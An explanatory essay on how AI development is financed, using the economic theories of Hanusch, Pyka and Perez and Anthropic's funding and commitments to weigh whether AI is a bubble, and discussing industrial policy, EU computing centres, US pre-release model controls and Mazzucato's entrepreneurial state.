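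AI developers get their money from many kinds of investor. Anthropic says the backers of its 2026 funding round include venture capital firms, asset managers, Singapore's state investors GIC and Temasek, and three makers of memory chips, and that the round includes $15 billion cloud companies had already promised. It also pays for computing in less familiar ways. According to Forkast, private lenders finance its use of Google's chips, it leases a SpaceX data centre for about $1.25 billion a month, and the chip maker AMD has offered to invest up to $5 billion.

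Much of the investment in AI goes to a few firms. Crunchbase, which tracks start-up funding, counted about $200 billion invested in AI companies in 2025, roughly 40% of it in developers of general models. There are far more application companies, but each needs much less money.

### Three pillars and a corridor

Hanusch and Pyka describe industry, finance and the public sector as the three "pillars" of an economy. They claim that the three develop together, so any one can hold back the others. A country with good engineers and willing investors still can't build an AI industry if its power grid lacks the capacity for data centres.

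Hanusch and Pyka see two ways finance can do damage. Investors who dislike uncertainty may demand quick results, such as through quarterly reports, which makes it hard for a firm to commit to ten years of research. Investors may also misread an early sign of a breakthrough and copy one another's enthusiasm until share prices collapse.

Healthy development therefore takes place in what they call a narrow corridor, with speculative excess above it and stagnation below. They give three cases:

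| Country | What happened, according to Hanusch and Pyka | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Long-term ties between banks, firms and workers suited the stable technologies of the post-war decades but adapted too slowly to information technology | Fell into stagnation around 1980 |
| Japan | Similar ties brought similar success, but finance overheated in the late 1980s | Left the corridor at the top, then had a decade of almost no growth |
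| United States | Lost ground after the war, then gained from technology start-ups and private research in the 1990s | Returned to the corridor |

The corridor has no measured edges, and the two economists placed each country in it after seeing how its economy had done. In 2005 they praised the United States for its growth in the 1990s and did not mention the 2000 crash in its technology shares. Anyone who relied on the corridor then would have had no warning of the financial crisis. After the crisis, *A Neo-Schumpeterian Approach towards Public Sector Economics* (Hanusch, Pyka and Wackermann, 2009) used the United States and Japan as examples of overheating.

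The case of Ireland comes closer to a successful prediction. Hanusch and colleagues say they had found it above the corridor in 2007, shortly before its crash. Their published method groups 14 European countries by measures such as research spending, tax rates and internet access. It can show that Ireland's public sector was unusual, but it includes nothing on bank lending or house prices, which were central to the Irish crash.

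They call the corridor "purely illustrative", and it is useful for little more than illustration. To make it testable, someone would have to set its edges in advance. Bank regulators already do something similar when they compare a country's total credit, relative to output, with its long-run trend. But that measure would miss much of the AI boom, because technology companies have funded a lot of it from profits and share sales.

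Hanusch and Pyka also want central banks to watch share and property prices as well as consumer prices. This is reasonable because innovation can keep consumer prices low while a bubble grows. But higher interest rates hurt sound start-ups as much as hopeless ones, and Hanusch and colleagues warn that a sudden switch from cheap to expensive money can start a panic.

### Why new technologies attract bubbles

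Perez has a more detailed account of the same danger. It starts when the industries of an old technological revolution run out of profitable projects. A car maker can't easily leave the car industry, because its factories, staff and suppliers all belong to it. An investor can sell the car maker's shares in an afternoon. Money therefore moves to new technologies sooner than established firms do, and a sequence follows:

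1. **Installation** lasts about 20 to 30 years. Investors back new firms against the resistance of old ones, and early successes attract imitators.
2. **A bubble** usually forms towards the end of installation. Investors come to think that any project of the right kind will pay, and more money arrives than the new industries can use.
3. **The turning point** is a crash and a recession of uncertain length. Public anger leads governments to regulate finance and support demand.
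4. **Deployment** lasts another 20 to 30 years. Established producers, including many of the new firms, take over from financiers, and the technology spreads through the whole economy.

In the 1840s, British investors believed that a railway between almost any two towns would make money. Parliament approved about 9,500 miles of new routes in 1846 alone. Companies never built roughly a third of that mileage, and railway shares lost more than half their value by 1850. The approvals of those years still led to over 6,000 miles of railway, which carried passengers and coal for generations.

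A bad investment can leave something useful behind. Suppose a railway line costs £1 million to build and earns £20,000 a year. If investors want a 5% return, the line is worth £400,000. The company goes bankrupt, another company buys the line for that price, and the trains keep running. The first investors have lost £600,000, but towns along the route have a railway that nobody would have built if investors had judged its profits correctly.

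That doesn't make the bubble a good thing overall. The £1 million might have built houses or a more useful line, and people who own no railway shares lose their jobs in the recession. Perez herself asks whether there might be a less painful way to pay for new infrastructure.

The timing in Perez's model is also unreliable. She dates the computer age from 1971, so installation should have ended by about 2001, when the dot-com bubble had just burst. Yet in a 2022 post listed in her *Articles and Blogs*, she was still explaining why installation had lasted so long, which she attributed mainly to China and a financial system cut off from the real economy. She also treats the surge that began in the 1870s as peculiar, so two of the only five revolutions she compares fit the model awkwardly. Perez offers the model as an aid to studying history, and it is a good one, but it can't be used to predict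 when a crash will come.

### Which phase is AI in?

Perez expects a crash. "I have not seen a golden age happening without a crash," she says in The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025). She fears it could spread, because global debt is more than three times the world's yearly output. Since she counts AI as part of the computer age, this would be at least the second great bubble of the same revolution, and her original sequence doesn't include a second one.

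Others apply the same theory differently. In one scenario in Creative Strategies' *The AI Bubble Question*, AI is the start of a sixth revolution, so a bubble would be due. A 2022 passage on Wladawsky-Berger's blog argues that the largest technology companies were already in the deployment period, because they funded their investment from their own profits.

How companies pay for AI is more useful evidence of whether the industry will last than the phase it is said to be in. If a company spends its own profits on a data centre that turns out to be useless, its shareholders lose money. If it borrowed to build the data centre, its lenders may also lose money and stop lending to other companies. Anthropic's leases and private credit suggest that AI now depends more on outside finance than big technology companies did in 2022.

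### The case for a bubble

In a bubble, investors pay much more for something than its later profits can justify. By November 2026, some investors were valuing Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, down from an expected $2 trillion, according to 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic更新招股书*, an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. If investors eventually pay 20 times yearly profit and the company keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit, then to be worth $1.5 trillion it would need revenue of $300 billion a year, more than four times its rate in the third quarter. It would need even more revenue to give investors a return for the years they waited.

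Anthropic has also promised to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. This is 13 years' revenue at the third-quarter rate. The timing makes it less extreme:

| Commitment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total | $895.4 billion |
| Due by September 2027 | $69.8 billion |
| Due by the end of 2030 | About $447.5 billion |
| Conditional, or open to cancellation before it takes effect | $213.8 billion |

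Some of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments run until 2045, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments for computing that the total excludes.

Anthropic's commitments up to 2030 average about $105 billion a year. In the third quarter, it spent 58% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure. To keep that share while meeting the commitments, it would need average revenue of about $180 billion a year, or 2.7 times the third-quarter rate. That is possible, since its revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, but growth had slowed from 144% in the quarter before. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts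 also cost the company about $600 million between the two quarters.

The companies also depend on one another. Chip makers and cloud companies invest in an AI developer, which then buys chips and cloud computing from them. These investments can be sensible, because a supplier may understand its customer better than a bank does. They can also make demand look stronger than it is, and they spread losses if the developer fails. Anthropic warns that some partners need outside loans to build its computing capacity, and that this capacity could arrive late, shrink or cost more if lenders become cautious.

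### The case against

Anthropic has real customers, who paid it twelve times as much as a year earlier. Its operating loss of $567 million included about $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Nolan reports that, without those charges and pay in shares, its operating profit was 15% of revenue, down from 19% in the previous quarter. This measure somewhat overstates its profitability, because pay in shares is a cost to shareholders. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice what falls due in the first year.

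The price of computing is even better evidence. Anthropic paid significantly more for computing on short contracts than on long ones. If there were too many data centres, short contracts would be cheap, because owners would rather rent out idle chips at a low price than earn nothing. So at least in the autumn of 2026, AI developers had too little computing capacity, whereas the railway companies of the late 1840s had too much rail capacity.

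A shortage of capacity can turn into a glut, because everyone orders more at once and it arrives years later. A shortage also doesn't show that AI's final users get their money's worth, and OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was still larger than its revenue. Demand for AI can easily be strong while share prices are too high. *AI's double bubble trouble* (Thornhill, 2025) suggests that AI is probably both a "good" industrial bubble and a "bad" financial one. That seems to describe the risk correctly, although a fall from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion is not yet a crash.

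### What a crash would leave behind

Creative Strategies says that telecommunications companies laid far too much optical fibre before 2001, but that customers were using all of it by 2010. AI investors can't count on the same outcome, because chips age much faster than fibre or railway track.

If demand arrives five years late, a data centre loses much more of its value than a railway does. A £100 million railway that lasts 50 years would lose a tenth of its useful life, leaving £90 million of its value. A £100 million data centre might have £60 million in chips that last five years and £40 million in buildings and power connections that last 25. After five years, the chips would be worth nothing and the rest would be worth £32 million. These lifetimes and costs are invented, but the difference would be large with any realistic numbers.

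This example somewhat understates what an AI crash would leave behind. Owners would rent out their chips cheaply rather than leave them idle for five years, so a crash could give universities and small start-ups more computing power than they could otherwise afford. New power lines would last for decades, engineers would keep their experience, and published model weights would stay available. But the physical remains would still be worth much less than those of the railway mania, which weakens the argument that an AI bubble would eventually pay for itself.

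### Two ways for policy to fail

Hanusch and Pyka argue for government action because markets can make both of Eliasson's errors, dropping a promising path too early or staying too long on an exhausted one. Drawing on the philosopher John Rawls, they also argue that since nobody knows who will win or lose from an innovation, people could agree in advance that the public will support risky projects and that successful firms will accept obligations in return.

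Governments have made the same errors in funding AI research. Britain cut most of its AI funding in the 1970s after a critical official report. In 1982 Japan began a ten-year programme to build special computers for logic-based AI, but ordinary computers overtook them. Canada is a better precedent. Its research institute CIFAR began supporting a small group working on neural networks in 2004, when few others were interested. A modest sum kept the research going until better chips and more data made it useful. Small grants to several rival methods are a low-cost way to protect against both errors.

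Government purchasing can help a new industry once it has a product to sell. In the early 1960s, the American military and space programme bought nearly all the integrated circuits that firms produced. Manufacturers learned from filling those orders, and prices fell far enough for civilian buyers. In Saviotti and Pyka's model, early sales likewise improve the product and bring in more customers. A hospital system that buys AI could help medical software develop in the same way. But it might become dependent on one supplier, so its contracts should specify the result, such as fewer missed tumours, and allow a change of model.

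Competition policy matters because established firms have good reasons to block newcomers. Hanusch and colleagues argue that countries with low barriers to entry, public credit and flexible rules for university spin-offs took the lead in information technology and biotechnology during the 1980s. Germany later found it extremely expensive to catch up in biotechnology. Protecting a national champion in AI could leave a country similarly behind, especially if the best method changes.

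Retraining helps people leave an exhausted technological path. In *A Comprehensive Neo-Schumpeterian Perspective on Today's Economic Problems*, Hanusch, Pyka and Wackermann describe policies that work badly together: strict limits on dismissal, little training, and unemployment benefits that don't encourage people to learn a new occupation. People's skills then decline further while they are out of work. The authors prefer Denmark's approach, which combines benefits with active retraining, but they don't measure how much it helped.

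If firms respond to AI mainly by not hiring beginners, as some job studies suggest, then training for people who have lost a job misses many of those affected. Paid apprenticeships might reach more of them. Officials also can't know which skills will be useful in ten years, so sending everyone to the same programming course would be risky.

### Europe's computing centres

The European Union's planned "gigafactories", large public-private computing centres for AI, are meant to keep an alternative path of development open. The EU plans to build seven for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). Anthropic alone spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in three months. At that rate, it would spend roughly the cost of the whole EU plan in a year.

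This is too little for several European developers to match the American leaders. It could still matter a great deal to universities and to start-ups that adapt open models, which need far less computing power. But the chips will age quickly, and the centres could be left with expensive equipment designed for the AI of 2026. The EU could reduce this risk by buying chips in stages and closing centres that few people use. It could also give researchers vouchers to spend with any cloud provider, which would let them choose but send much of the money to American companies.

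Computing power is only one of Europe's shortages. A start-up in Lisbon that gets free chips still has to find investors and sell across a fragmented market. The idea of three pillars is useful here because it draws attention to these other shortages.

### American controls on new models

The United States government has influenced the AI industry by delaying products. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*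 (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

Delaying the release of an AI model is expensive. If a model's market share halves every 12 weeks, releasing it 30 days late while rivals keep to their schedules loses about a fifth of its revenue, assuming the market stays the same size. Giving officials early access to a model need not delay its release if they test it while the company finishes its own checks. Unclear rules probably harm small developers more than large ones.

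The two errors are a poor guide to whether such controls are right because both concern missed opportunities. A model that is promising as a product may also help criminals break into hospital computer systems. Hanusch and Pyka judge policy by whether it supports future development, but that standard doesn't determine how much danger to accept in return. Hanusch and colleagues admit that their approach has so far given only moderate attention to fairness and the distribution of gains.

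### Should the state be an entrepreneur?

In *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), the economist Mariana Mazzucato argues that public agencies often take the earliest and largest risks, before venture capital firms are interested. The internet, satellite navigation and the research behind Apple's voice assistant Siri all had American public funding. She thinks the state should choose ambitious goals, create markets as well as repair them, and share in the profits.

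Her best example on profits is a pair of American government loans. The solar company Solyndra went bankrupt in 2011 after receiving a guaranteed loan of $535 million. Tesla repaid its $465 million loan early and became one of the world's most valuable companies. Taxpayers bore the loss on Solyndra but got only their money back with interest from Tesla, whereas a venture capital firm would have asked for shares. At 5% interest, making up a $535 million loss takes a year's interest on more than $10 billion of good loans.

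Deirdre McCloskey and Alberto Mingardi reject much of this in *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (2020). They argue that a government that pays for a military network does not create the online businesses that later use it. This is close to Schumpeter's distinction between invention and innovation. Other critics say that Mazzucato selects successes and gives too little weight to failures such as Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France paid for and almost no airline bought. Owning shares in successful companies would also give a government a reason to protect them from newcomers.

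Mazzucato makes a persuasive case for public funding of early research, since private investors can rarely collect enough of its benefits. Her critics reply, also persuasively, that the need for this funding doesn't make officials good at choosing products. Private money for general AI models has been so plentiful that public money would add little. Public money could do more for work that companies find hard to sell, such as open scientific data, independent safety tests and currently unfashionable methods.
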